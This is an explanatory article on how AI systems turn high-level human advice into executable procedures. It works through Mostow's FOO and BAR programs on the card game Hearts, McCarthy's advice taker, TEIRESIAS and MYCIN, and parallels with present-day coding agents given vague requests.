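# Turning high-level human advice into executable behavior

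## Why advice cannot simply be executed

Advice-taking is the area of artificial intelligence research on machines that improve at a task because a person has told them something about it. People usually give advice in general terms, but a machine can only run definite procedures over the data and actions it has. The advice therefore has to be converted into a procedure, which can be hard even when the advice is simple.

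In Hearts, a card game in which players try not to collect certain cards, an experienced player might tell a beginner, "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left". (To lead is to play the first card of a round.) The advice is clear and usually sound, but the beginner cannot follow it directly because players cannot see their opponents' cards (Mostow, 1983, *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*).

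Users of present-day software agents meet a similar difficulty. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, reads files, runs commands and changes code on a user's behalf. A copy of Anthropic's guide, jaan.to's *Best Practices for Claude Code* (2026), gives "make the dashboard look better" as an example of a request to improve on. The agent can edit the dashboard, but the standard for "better" exists only in the user's head. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, the agent stops when the work "looks done", and that appearance is the only signal available unless the agent has a check it can run. The guide recommends pasting in a picture of the design, then having the agent build it, take a screenshot and compare the two. The agent can make this comparison, but it captures only as much of "better" as the user put into the picture.

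### The rules of Hearts

Several of the programs that researchers built to study advice use the card game Hearts. In the American version that Pagat's *Hearts* describes, four players each receive 13 cards from an ordinary deck. Before most hands, each player passes three cards to another player. One player then leads a card, and the others in turn must follow suit, which means playing a card of the same suit if they have one. A player who has none is "void" in that suit and may play anything. The four cards make a trick. Whoever played the highest card of the suit led takes the trick and leads the next one. Nobody may lead a heart until one has been played on an earlier trick, unless they hold only hearts.

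Each heart a player takes adds one point to their score, and the queen of spades adds 13. The other cards are worth nothing, so a hand contains 26 points. Play continues until someone reaches 100, and the lowest score wins. A player who takes every heart and the queen of spades has "shot the moon" and, instead of scoring 26, either subtracts 26 from their own score or adds 26 to everyone else's. Many people also count the jack of diamonds as minus ten.

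The rules show why the beginner's advice is good. If a player leads the nine of clubs, an opponent with no clubs can throw the queen of spades onto the trick, and the leader takes 13 points if nobody plays a higher club. Board Game Arena's *Tips hearts* gives the extreme case, in which three full rounds of clubs have been played and one player holds the last club. Leading it lets everyone else dump cards on that player.

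### Advice and operationalization

Advice is information that a person or program, called the advisor, gives to help a learner act better. It is usually more general than any single action, and it often comes without details of when or how to apply it. In *Brainstormer*, Jones (1990) defines advice by its purpose, as information communicated with the intent of helping an agent make progress on a problem. Other researchers have used the word for almost any outside input to a learning program.

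Advice is operational when the learner can carry it out with the data and actions available to it. Operationalization converts advice that is not operational into a procedure the learner can carry out, if necessary an approximate one. Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979), in *Operationalizing Heuristics*, described this as transforming expressions that are well defined but not "effective" into ones that a machine can execute. In a card game, for example, it is clear what it means for an opponent to have no clubs, and the only difficulty is finding out whether that is true.

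*Varieties of Operationality*, by Dietterich and Bennett, traces the word "operational" to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that one knows the meaning of a theoretical term only if one has a procedure for identifying instances of it. Mostow and Hayes-Roth gave the word a broader meaning when they brought it into machine learning. Dietterich and Bennett find three separate ideas in the early Hearts work: the player can actually execute the advice during the game, can do so efficiently, and may achieve the original goal only approximately. Only executability goes back to Bridgman. The other two involve a trade-off, since a common way to make a procedure faster is to let it be wrong some of the time.

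Whether advice is operational depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Dietterich and Bennett describe a problem as a goal, an environment and a set of resource limits. In Hearts, the goal might be to win, the environment includes the rules and the hidden hands, and the limit might be 30 seconds to choose a card. Changing any of these can make the same advice operational or stop it from being so. For example, a player who cheated by using a mirror to see the other hands could follow the advice about void suits as it stands. Even a version that relied on counting clubs would be impossible to follow for a player with no memory of earlier tricks.

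If an agent can operationalize a piece of advice and then act on the result, the advice seems to have been operational for that agent from the start. Dietterich and Bennett resolve this paradox by separating the agent that reformulates the advice from the agent that acts on it. Mostow's programs FOO and BAR, for instance, only reformulate advice, and a Hearts player, human or machine, would use their output. The two agents can also be parts of one system.

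### Missing data, missing actions, missing conditions

Advice about void suits refers to information the learner lacks, so the learner needs a substitute that it can observe. *Learning to Use Operational Advice* (Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues) describes two substitutes from Mostow's work. An opponent who failed to follow suit in clubs on an earlier trick has no clubs. And if every club has been played or is in the player's own hand, all the opponents are out of clubs. The player can also count cards. If the three opponents hold only two clubs between them, at least one opponent has none, although the player cannot tell which.

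All of these tests are reliable when they give a positive answer, but they miss cases. An opponent may have run out of clubs two tricks ago without yet having had occasion to show it. A player who relies on the tests will then lead a club that the advisor, who can see all the hands, would have warned against. The advice was about the cards opponents hold, but the procedure can use only what the player can prove about those cards.

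An action gap arises when advice calls for something that is not among the learner's moves. Hearts players tell each other to "flush the queen", that is, to make whoever holds the queen of spades play it, but a player can only choose a card from their own hand. Fürnkranz and colleagues report an operational version of this advice, which is to lead spades until the queen has been played. Each spade lead forces the other players to follow suit, so the holder of the queen gradually runs out of other spades to play. A more careful version requires the lead to be lower than the queen, so that the player leading does not capture her. Neither version guarantees the result, since a holder with enough low spades can keep playing those until the spade leads stop.

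That translation also leaves out a condition. Taken literally, "lead spades as long as the queen is not out" also applies to a player who is holding the queen, and who would be throwing away the low spades that protect it. A human advisor would hardly think to mention this exception. This is a condition gap, in which the learner has the data and the moves but does not know when the advice applies.

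Condition gaps remain even after careful work on the other two. Fürnkranz and colleagues started from advice that was already operational and found that it still lacked information about when to follow it, or what to do when two pieces of advice conflicted. One piece, "get the lead", recommends cards that will take the current trick. Another, "avoid taking points", recommends cards that are certain not to take points on it. Once a heart has been played on the trick, no card can satisfy both. Shooting the moon creates a worse problem. A player who has taken the queen of spades and eleven hearts should try hard to take the last two hearts, so "avoid taking points" is then close to the worst advice available. It was good advice a few tricks earlier, and nothing in its wording indicates when it stops applying.

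Jones gives two reasons why it is unfair to blame advisors for leaving so much out. People never communicate everything relevant; they give enough for the listener to reconstruct the message from context. And to spell out exactly how to use the advice, an advisor would need detailed knowledge of the learner's internal workings, which few advisors have. On this view, gaps are normal in advice, and a learner that cannot fill them will need a great deal of help.

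The same omissions turn up in requests to software agents. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what the user left unclear: the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the constraints on what the agent may do. Each can be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings, or missing. One task replaces a precise request for the number of lines in a file with a request for a suitable summary. Another asks for a sales report but no longer says which source of figures is authoritative. These categories don't match the three gaps one to one, because they describe the request and the gaps describe the learner. Still, an unnamed source leaves the agent short of data, and an unstated restriction leaves it without a condition. A vague goal is perhaps best seen as missing data too, since the agent doesn't know what the user would accept.

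### Demonstrations and scores

Advice is one of several ways to teach a machine. Another is demonstration, in which the teacher performs the task while the learner watches. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines advice, by contrast, as what a teacher can communicate without performing the task. A learner who watches an expert decline to lead a club can copy the action, but has to guess the reason for it and therefore when to repeat it. The advice about void suits gives the learner the reason, but the learner must then work out what action to take.

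A score conveys less than either. A player who ends a hand with 14 points knows that it went badly, but not which card was the mistake or which would have been better. Najar and Chetouani nonetheless count a teacher's ratings of a learner's actions as a kind of advice, since the teacher can give them without playing. The usage is defensible, but a bare rating has no content to translate, such as a reference to suits, opponents or queens, so the problem of operationalization hardly arises.

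Their survey also separates general advice, which a teacher can give before the task begins, from contextual advice such as "not that one", which depends on the situation when it is given. They describe general advice as self-sufficient, meaning it includes everything needed to convert it into usable form. That seems too strong for Hearts. The advice about void suits is general, but only a learner that already knows the rules about following suit could turn it into a test on past tricks.

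### Reinforcement learning, neural networks and language models

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. It receives a numerical reward for what it does and learns to maximize the total over time. In Hearts, the reward might be minus the points in each trick the program takes. A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation, or how probable each action should be. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation and then following a specified policy. If the Q-values are accurate, choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each situation is a good policy.

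The learner can improve these estimates as it plays. In the method called Q-learning, it makes the following correction after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the new situation. The "max" picks out the best action a′ available in s′. The number γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose a program estimates that it will lose 2 points from now on if it leads the king of spades, so Q is −2. It leads the king and captures the queen, for a reward of −13, and estimates that it will lose one more point after that. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the new estimate is −2 + 0.1 × (−13 − 1 + 2), or −3.2. After enough such losses, the program will stop leading the king in that situation, without ever storing anything like the sentence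 "don't lead the king while the queen is out".

Many programs store a policy or a set of Q-values in a neural network, which is a collection of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. In the simplest kind, the unit outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit might have one input that is 1 when an opponent has failed to follow suit in clubs and another that is 1 when every club is accounted for, both with a weight of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit outputs 1 if either input is 1, while a threshold of 1.5 requires both. Most networks use a smooth rise instead of a sharp step, because training adjusts the weights a little at a time based on how the output changes.

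A language model is a large neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and usually train further to follow instructions. Its output is text, which may be an answer, a computer program or a command to run. Agents such as Claude Code combine a language model with what Huang and colleagues call a harness, the software that assembles the material the model reads and manages its use of tools. Mostow and Hayes-Roth had to represent Hearts in a formal programming language before their methods could use it. A language model accepts the advice in English and has already learned much of what advisors leave unsaid from its training.

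Anthropic tells users that Claude can infer intent but cannot read their minds. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, describes a mode that uses the text of the user's goal as both the opening instruction and the test of whether the task is complete. That works well for a goal such as making a set of tests pass. If the goal is to make the dashboard look better, the agent has to check its work against that same vague instruction.

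## The advice taker and the stages of taking advice

Researchers planned machines that take advice long before they could build them. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, whose behavior people could improve "merely by making statements to it". They would need to know little or nothing about how the program worked or what information it already had. McCarthy presented the idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and the paper appeared in 1959.

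McCarthy started from the fact that no learning program of his time could have discovered an abstract principle of checkers. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weights it gave to different features of a position, and could play differently when it reached a position it had previously lost. McCarthy thought the limitation came from how programs represented behavior. If a behavior is stored as a network of artificial neurons or a list of machine instructions, a change that is simple to describe in words may have no simple counterpart in that representation. He compared this to breeding animals by mutating their blueprints, which would mostly produce warts and parts that did not fit together.

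McCarthy knew of no way to express abstractions except language, so he concluded that for a program to learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". This is too strong as a claim about all learning, because a Q-learning program can learn to stop leading the king of spades even if nobody can tell it anything about kings. But McCarthy accepted that machines could learn simple changes of a kind their programmers had anticipated, so his argument is better read as one about abstract principles.

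### Statements instead of commands

People instruct computers mainly with commands (imperative sentences), but they instruct each other mainly by describing the situation (declarative sentences), adding a few commands to say what they want. McCarthy saw advantages in both. A procedure made of commands runs faster because its steps are already laid out, and it requires no previous knowledge from the machine. Declarative sentences let the machine use what it already knows and deduce consequences from it. Their order also matters less, so an advisor can more easily add afterthoughts.

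In Hearts, the command "don't lead clubs once an opponent has thrown a heart on a club" helps only with choosing a lead. A program could use a statement about the game, "a player who doesn't follow suit has no cards of that suit," to work out the same command and also to narrow down who holds the missing clubs, but it would have to do that reasoning itself.

The advice taker would store its statements in formal logic. A deduction routine would derive everything that followed in one step from a list of premises. Whenever a conclusion had the form of a command, the program would carry it out. Earlier programs that worked with logic, such as the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, had their problem-solving strategies built into the code. McCarthy wanted to express the strategies as statements too, so that an advisor could improve them in the same way as the program's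 other statements.

### Getting to the airport

In McCarthy's worked example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to go to the airport. The premise at(I, desk) gives the speaker's position. Similar premises place the desk and the car at home, and home and the airport in the county. Home is "walkable" and the county is "drivable". The goal is want(at(I, airport)).

The program also has rules about travel. Within a walkable place, the speaker can walk from one spot to another. Within a drivable place, a speaker who is at the car can drive it from where it stands to another spot. Having gone somewhere, the speaker is there. From these premises the argument runs roughly as follows:

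1. The desk and the car are both at home, so a speaker who is at the desk can walk to the car. In symbols, at(I, desk) → can(go(desk, car, walking)).
2. Home and the airport are both in the county, so a speaker who is at the car can drive to the airport.
3. Walking to the car would put the speaker at the car, and driving to the airport would put the speaker at the airport.
4. Being at the desk therefore makes possible an action that leads to being at the car. McCarthy writes this relation as canachult(x, y, z), meaning that when x holds, the speaker can do y and it will ultimately bring about z. The same relation holds for the drive.
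5. The walk ends where the drive begins, so a general rule joins them into one two-step program that leads from the desk to the airport.
6. The last rule is x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y). In words, if x is true now, doing y and then z would achieve w, and the speaker wants w, then do y.

The result is do(go(desk, car, walking)), a command to walk to the car.

The example assumes that the program has already picked 17 premises from everything it knows. McCarthy wrote that any intelligence the advice taker had would lie in this choice, since deducing consequences from its whole memory would take too long. He sketched a search that would start from the goal and move to more general versions of it. The program would probably find nothing under "want to be at the airport". Looking under "want to be at x" would turn up the travel rules and an instruction to check where the speaker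 is, and looking under "want x" would turn up the general rules about achieving goals. He did not follow the search to the end and had not yet settled on a notation for some of the statements it needed.

### Bar-Hillel's objections

*Discussion of the Paper* opens with an attack by the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He thought the decisive question was how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would find the few that mattered. People often fail at this, and he doubted that any program could sort all facts into relevant and irrelevant ones for any given problem.

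He also denied that the command to walk to the car followed from the premises "in any serious sense", because a taxi might be cheaper or the traveler might decide to cancel the flight. And the example left out time, although the right plan depends on when the flight leaves, how far away the airport is and how fast the car can go.

The command does follow from the premises as McCarthy wrote them, so the objection is to the last rule, which treats any workable plan as a plan to carry out. If someone told the program how to call a taxi and ride in it to the airport, the same rule would also produce a command to call the taxi, and nothing in the premises would favor one command over the other. Telling the program that the car has a flat tire would not remove the command to drive, because in ordinary logic a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows from the old ones. Declarative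 sentences therefore make some advice easy to add later, but to add an exception like this one, the advisor would have to rewrite the driving rule.

McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. He said the logic was supposed to be faultless, but nobody could guarantee the premises. He agreed that real problems would need a more complex model. Unlike Bar-Hillel, he thought the conceptual difficulties already appeared in the simple model, and that solving them there would make the extra complexity easy to add.

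McCarthy's reply about the word "at" was stronger. Bar-Hillel had objected that one of the premises seemed to treat nearness as transitive, which it is not. McCarthy answered that "at" stood only for the relation between a place and a part of it, and none of the steps above uses the disputed premise. His reply about finding relevant facts was weak. He said he had not stored "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" because a county with many places would need a separate sentence for every pair of them. That is a good reason to store general rules, but it does not explain how a program would find the right ones.

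The advice taker was a proposal, not a running system. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who defended McCarthy in the discussion, said that the real test was whether small changes could make the program work, and that nobody knew yet. *Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT progress report by McCarthy and Marvin Minsky from around the start of 1960, said that Minsky and a colleague named Russell had begun programming a version, starting with routines for breaking goals into subgoals. It also said that the advice taker would be written in a new programming language, LISP. McCarthy's paper had called the design a joint project with Minsky, but in a note added in 1996 he called this "wishful thinking".

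### Five stages

According to lecture notes from Cardiff University, there were very few attempts to build advice-taking systems until the late 1970s. The work that followed is often described in five stages. Cardiff University's *Automated Advice Taking* lists them as request, interpret, operationalize, integrate and evaluate. The advice "avoid taking points" in the game of Hearts can illustrate each stage.

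The request stage covers how the program gets advice. The program may ask for general tips, or it may find a weakness in its own knowledge and ask for a remedy. For example, a Hearts program that had just taken the queen of spades could ask what it should have done differently. Some systems don't request advice. With RATLE, the system described in Maclin and Shavlik (1996), *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, a person watches the learner and can offer suggestions at any time. RATLE then takes these suggestions through much the same stages.

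Interpreting the advice means translating it into the program's internal language. A person did this by hand for Mostow's program FOO, and Cardiff University's *Example Learning System* gives the result as (avoid (take-points me) (trick)). This translation applies the advice to a single trick rather than the whole hand, a choice the English left open. Avoiding points in each trick can conflict with avoiding them over the whole hand, because a player who plays low to lose every early trick may have only high cards left when hearts are played.

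The program still cannot act on this expression, because it doesn't specify which card to play. Operationalizing it means finding a rule based on cards the player can see, which FOO did through a series of program transformations. One simple rule for a player following suit is to play a card lower than one already played in that suit. That card cannot win the trick, so the player takes no points. A rough equivalent for a player who is leading is to play a low card and hope that someone plays a higher one.

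Next the program has to integrate the new rule with those it already has, without creating contradictions or needless duplicates. Suppose it already has a rule for getting rid of high cards, which is to play the highest card available when playing last to a trick that contains no points. Under the new rule, it would play a low card on the same trick. Both rules are sensible, but the older one is probably better here, since the only drawback of taking the trick is having to lead the next one. The program could limit the new rule to tricks that contain points or might still receive some.

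Finally, the program has to evaluate what it has learned. It could play some hands with the new rule and compare the scores, or check the rule for errors before using it. The stages can then be repeated. In practice they often overlap, and Najar and Chetouani observe that reinforcement learning systems commonly merge the last three stages into one process.

Sources differ slightly on who should get credit for the list. Najar and Chetouani trace the general framework to work by Frederick Hayes-Roth, Philip Klahr and David Mostow dated 1980 and 1981, but cite Cohen and Feigenbaum (1982) and Maclin and Shavlik for the five-step summary. Nandivada's course slides on Maclin and Shavlik's system, *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (2000), credit the steps directly to the 1981 work. Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow probably came up with the stages, and Cohen and Feigenbaum turned them into the standard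 list.

### Learning from surprises

*Advice-taking and knowledge refinement* (Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow, 1980; published as a book chapter in 1981) focuses mainly on what happens after the learner starts using the advice. It describes learning a skill as a cycle. The learner gains an initial ability by understanding instructions and following advice. When it tries out this knowledge, some results are unexpected or unwelcome. The learner diagnoses the fault that caused them and repairs it, and the repaired knowledge goes through the cycle again.

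This depends on the learner having expectations. Suppose a program leads the six of clubs, expecting someone to play higher. Instead, two opponents play lower clubs, and the last, who has none, throws the queen of spades. The failed expectation points to a particular assumption, that an opponent held a higher club and would have to play it, while the resulting score does not. The program might repair its plan by leading a low club only while there are enough higher clubs among the opponents' cards. The new plan still relies on a guess about hidden hands, but a better one.

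To diagnose a fault this way, the program must record the assumptions behind the rule. If it stores only "lead a low card", it has no assumptions to check when the rule fails.

### Leaving the conversion to an expert

Other researchers gave the hard part to a person. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) described TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a medical expert correct another program, MYCIN. MYCIN used if-then rules to work out which bacteria were probably causing an infection, then recommended antibiotics.

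In Davis's example, MYCIN lists two likely bacteria. The expert replies that one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, is wrong and that two others are missing. TEIRESIAS traces the error back through MYCIN's reasoning. One rule had suggested *Pseudomonas* partly because MYCIN had not determined the organism's broad category. The expert says MYCIN should have concluded that the category was Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS shows the two existing rules that might have led to that conclusion and why neither applied. The expert judges both rules correct, so a rule must be missing, and TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for one.

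The expert types in English that the infection is primary bacteremia and the site is one of the sterile sites. TEIRESIAS, which works mainly from keywords, turns these two conditions into four. One of the extra conditions is that the patient caught the infection in the hospital. This patient had not, so the misread rule would have failed on the case it was meant to fix. TEIRESIAS translates its version back into English for approval, and the expert corrects it.

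The program then compares the new rule with similar ones and points out that most of them also mention where the organism entered the body. It suggests adding that the organism entered through the gastrointestinal tract, and the expert agrees. When MYCIN runs the case again, all three errors are gone, because establishing the category blocks the rule that suggested *Pseudomonas* and allows another rule to identify the two missing bacteria.

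The example shows that the parts of the system worked together, but it is weak evidence that doctors could use it to add new knowledge. Davis created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and the expert in the transcript is called "Dr. Davis". The method also assumed that MYCIN's way of reasoning was sound and that the expert understood it well enough to write rules for it.

Working from a particular mistake gives the expert a more specific question, though. Davis contrasts asking an expert "What should I know about the patient?" with showing them the facts of a case, the program's wrong answer and the reasoning behind it, and asking what they know that the program doesn't. The mistake also makes Bar-Hillel's problem of relevance much smaller, since TEIRESIAS can concentrate on the rules that MYCIN used or could have used in that case.

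Najar and Chetouani call the Hearts system that Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow described in 1981 the first advice taker. The TEIRESIAS session is dated December 18, 1975, so TEIRESIAS would predate it if correcting a program's rules counts as giving it advice. The two approaches leave different amounts of work to a person, but both need one. FOO needed someone to encode the advice, and the user of Mostow's later program BAR still had to choose between alternative plans for converting it.

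TEIRESIAS requires the expert to give advice that is already close to operational. A version for Hearts would wait for a bad trick and ask for a rule about which card to play in that situation; it would not accept "avoid taking points". The rule does not record the general principle behind it. As a result, experts on the MYCIN project came across old rules that seemed to make very little sense and could not tell why anyone had added them. TEIRESIAS therefore asks for a short explanation of each new rule and stores it with the rule. The explanation is for human readers, and MYCIN does not use it in its reasoning.

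## Transforming advice about Hearts into procedures

Mostow and Hayes-Roth planned a program that would take a description of a task in English, some advice on how to do it, and definitions of the concepts in the advice. It would translate all this into a formal language, make each piece of advice operational, fit the pieces together and then perform the task. Jack Mostow later built the middle part, which corresponds to the operationalize stage of the five described earlier. His program FOO, short for First Operational Operationalizer, was the subject of his 1981 thesis. It rewrites a piece of advice step by step until the result refers only to things a Hearts player can see and do.

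### What a person had to supply

A person must first translate the advice by hand into a formal language that resembles LISP. For example, "avoid taking points" becomes (avoid (take-points me) (trick)). Every expression is a list in parentheses. The first word names an operation or a relation, and the rest are the things it applies to.

A person also has to define the concepts. *Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1987) reproduces several of Mostow's definitions. A player is void in a suit if the player has no cards of that suit. The point cards are the set of cards that have points. A trick is a two-step scenario in which each player plays a card and then the winner takes the trick. These definitions express only the rules of Hearts, in a form that FOO can substitute into other expressions.

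The rules for transforming expressions don't mention Hearts. Each rule specifies when it applies and how to rewrite the expression. One replaces a concept with its definition. Two others handle statements the player cannot check. FOO can replace such a statement with "it is highly probable that" the statement is true, or with "it is possible that" it is true, which counts as true unless the player knows otherwise. Mostow tried the programs mainly on Hearts but also ran some tests on composing music.

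Finally, FOO has no method for choosing which transformation to apply at each step, so the user has to choose. According to Ellman, some derivations take more than 100 steps. Even with only two applicable transformations at each step, there would be about 10^30 sequences of 100 steps, and most would presumably not produce a usable rule. FOO's derivations therefore show that a chain of small, general steps can turn a piece of advice into a playable rule, but not that a machine could have found the chain. FOO also worked on the advice without relating it to a particular hand.

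### From "avoid taking points" to "play a low card"

The derivation begins by unfolding, which means replacing concepts with their definitions. To avoid an event during a stretch of play is to achieve a situation in which the event does not happen during it. FOO unfolds "avoid" in this way, then unfolds "trick" into its two steps:

```
(achieve (not (during
    (scenario (each p (players) (play-card p))
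              (take-trick (trick-winner)))
    (take-points me))))
```

In words, the player should make sure not to take points while everyone plays a card and the winner takes the trick. This version is longer than the original and brings FOO no closer to choosing a card, but it separates the trick into parts that FOO can analyze one at a time.

The next step is case analysis. A player could take points during the scenario either while the players play their cards or while the winner takes the trick. Nobody takes cards while the players are still playing them, so FOO drops the first case. Ellman lists an "intersection search" among the transformations at this stage, presumably to check whether playing a card and taking points have anything in common.

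That leaves the moment when the winner takes the trick. Taking a trick means taking each card in it, and taking points means taking some point card. FOO unfolds both concepts:

```
(achieve (not (exists c (cards-played)
              (exists d (point-cards)
              (during (take (trick-winner) c)
                      (take me d))))))
```

There should be no card c on the trick and no point card d such that my taking d happens during the winner's taking c. To determine when this would happen, FOO uses partial matching to compare (take (trick-winner) c) with (take me d). Both expressions describe someone taking a card, so they describe the same event if the trick winner is me and c is the same card as d. FOO replaces the "during" expression with those two conditions.

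FOO can then simplify. If c and d are the same card, the two "exists" clauses reduce to the condition that some card on the trick is a point card:

```
(achieve (not (and (trick-has-points)
                   (= (trick-winner) me))))
```

This means "don't win a trick that has points". So far the advice has kept its meaning, since a player takes points on a trick only by winning one that contains them. But it is still not operational, because unless the player is the last to play, they usually cannot tell who will win the trick or whether it will contain points.

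The rules of the game suggest how to continue. The winner is whoever plays the highest card of the suit led. The advice therefore forbids a combination of three things: the trick has points, my card is in the suit led, and my card is the highest of that suit. Forbidding the combination is logically the same as requiring that if the trick has points and my card is in the suit led, my card must not be the highest. After several more transformations, FOO arrives at an expression with this structure but weaker contents:

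```
(achieve (=> (and (possible (trick-has-points))
                  (in-suit-led (card-of me)))
             (low (card-of me))))
```

The arrow => means "if ... then". (Cardiff University prints it as >=, apparently by mistake.) The rule is to play a low card when following suit on a trick that might contain points.

Ellman points out that the rule covers fewer situations than the original advice, because it applies only to a player who is following suit. That restriction seems harmless, since a player who throws a card of another suit cannot win the trick and so cannot take points on it.

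The two approximations do more damage. FOO replaced "the trick has points" with "the trick may have points", which makes the rule apply too often. For much of a hand, an opponent who is void might throw a heart on almost any trick, so the condition is nearly always true. The player then plays low on many tricks that turn out to have no points, and keeps its high cards for later tricks that may have many.

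FOO also replaced "a card that will not win" with "a low card", but low cards sometimes win. Suppose someone leads the three of diamonds and the next player follows the rule by playing their lowest diamond, the six. If the last two players have no diamonds and throw hearts, the player with the six wins the trick and takes two points, so following the rule did not achieve what the advisor asked.

It is also unclear which cards count as low. A player holding only the jack, queen and king of diamonds might reasonably treat the jack as low or decide that none of them is. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a version from Mostow's thesis that any player can follow exactly: if the trick already has points, play a card lower than the highest one in it. But this version does not apply until a point card has been played, so it does not protect against one played later. For example, if the five of clubs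 is led and the second player holds the ace and four of clubs, this version gives no guidance, while FOO's other rule would recommend the four.

FOO's derivation does at least separate the steps that preserve meaning from those that are guesses. The unfolding and the case analysis preserve meaning, so if a low card wins a trick full of hearts, someone repairing the rule could go straight to the two approximations. Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow wanted a learner to make this kind of diagnosis when a result surprised it.

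### The same advice as a search

Mostow also turned "avoid taking points" into a heuristic search procedure, and wrote a chapter on the subject for a 1983 book on machine learning. A heuristic search looks through a set of possibilities for one that meets some condition, using shortcuts to avoid examining them all. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the resulting procedure suggests only cards that will definitely avoid taking points on the current trick.

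To guarantee that a card will not take points, a procedure has to check the ways the other players might complete the trick. For each legal card, it looks for a completion in which the player wins a trick that has points, and it can suggest the card only if it finds none.

Suppose in a four-player game someone leads the nine of clubs and the next player plays the jack. The third player holds the queen, ten and three of clubs. The queen is unsafe, because the last player might be out of clubs and throw a heart on it. The ten and the three are both safe because the jack already beats them, so the search returns both. The ten is probably better, because it gets rid of a higher card at no risk, whereas the rule "play a low card" would select the three.

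The example also shows why shortcuts matter. If 30 cards are unseen and one player has yet to play, there are up to 30 ways to complete the trick. If the player is leading, three opponents have yet to play, and each card in hand has up to 30 × 29 × 28, or 24,360, completions. But once a card is lower than another card of the suit led, it cannot win, so the procedure can approve it without looking at any completions.

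The search, however, often suggests no card. Suppose the player were second instead of third, facing only the nine of clubs, and held just the queen and the ten. Either card might win and collect a heart, so the search would suggest nothing. The low-card rule would suggest the ten, which is a sensible guess. When the search does suggest a card, it is always right, whereas the low-card rule nearly always suggests a card but is sometimes wrong. Both procedures come from the advice to "avoid taking points", and that wording does not show which one the advisor would prefer.

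### BAR and the choice of transformations

Mostow's next program, BAR, automated much of the work of choosing transformations. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the current situation with the goal and looks for an operation that would reduce a difference between them. In BAR, the current situation is an expression that the player cannot carry out, and the goal is an executable one.

BAR first has to find out which parts of an expression are causing the trouble. According to Ellman, a person labels each concept in the definitions for this purpose:

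- A predicate, which is a statement that may be true or false, is evaluable if the player can tell which it is.
- A function is computable if the player can work out its value.
- An event is controllable if the player can bring it about.
- A constraint is achievable if the player can make sure it holds.

"Point cards" gets a label marking it as operational, since every player knows which cards are worth points. "Void" gets the opposite label.

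BAR also has general rules for combining the labels. One is that a computable function of evaluable arguments is itself evaluable. Another is that an evaluable constraint on something the player controls is achievable. Take the requirement that my card be lower than the highest card on the table. I can see the cards on the table and compare them with mine, so the requirement is evaluable. I also control which card I play. BAR can conclude that the requirement is achievable, at least in the sense that it involves nothing hidden. (A player who has only high cards may still be unable to meet it.)

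The same reasoning applies to "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left". The player chooses which card to lead and can see its suit, but can't check directly whether an opponent is void in that suit, because the definition of "void" refers to the cards in the opponent's hand. BAR therefore needs a sequence of transformations that replaces this reference with something the player can check, and it can leave the rest of the advice unchanged.

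Earlier programs that used means-ends analysis typically relied on a manually written table of which operations reduce which differences. BAR instead analyzes the transformations themselves to find sequences that might help, as Mostow explains in his 1983 paper on the program. Someone can therefore add a new transformation without changing the rest of the program. BAR also plans in what he calls an abstraction space, a simplified version of the problem in which a program can work out the broad course of a solution before the details, much as a driver chooses which towns to pass through before choosing streets.

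Mostow reports that BAR reduced the number of alternatives by a factor of 1,000 compared with FOO. This leaves far less to search, but it does not measure the quality of the resulting Hearts advice. A person still had to choose among alternative plans.

That choice was hard to automate because the person making it has to know something about how Hearts is played. For the advice about void suits, one approximation rule would produce "don't lead a suit in which it is highly probable that an opponent is void", which is sensible. The other would produce "don't lead a suit in which an opponent may be void", which would rule out nearly every lead, because for most of the game an opponent may be void in any suit. Yet the "possible" rule worked well enough for "the trick has points". Both results are free of hidden information, so labels for what a player can evaluate or control do not distinguish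 the useful one from the useless one.

BAR could also turn the same advice into very different procedures by applying different sequences of transformations. That flexibility is valuable, but each additional version gives the user another choice to make.

### Putting the advice into play

Nearly twenty years after Mostow's thesis, Fürnkranz and colleagues knew of no program that had played Hearts with FOO's output. They built one, taking FOO's versions of 11 pieces of advice from an appendix to the thesis. Their version of Hearts had three players and no passing of cards, but it included shooting the moon and a special value for the jack of diamonds.

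They found two kinds of advice. One kind, which they called move-selection advice, recommends cards to play. It includes "get the lead", the two versions of "avoid taking points", two versions of "flush the queen", and "get void", which means trying to get rid of every card of some suit. FOO's version of "get void" does not specify which suit, so the researchers made four copies, one for each. That gave them nine pieces of move-selection advice.

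The rest of the advice, which they called advice for state abstraction, describes the state of the game without recommending anything. One piece determines whether the queen of spades is in the player's hand or has already been played. Others apply the two tests for void opponents described earlier. Another counts how many cards of each suit the players have played. Including separate copies for each suit and opponent, there were 17 of these descriptions.

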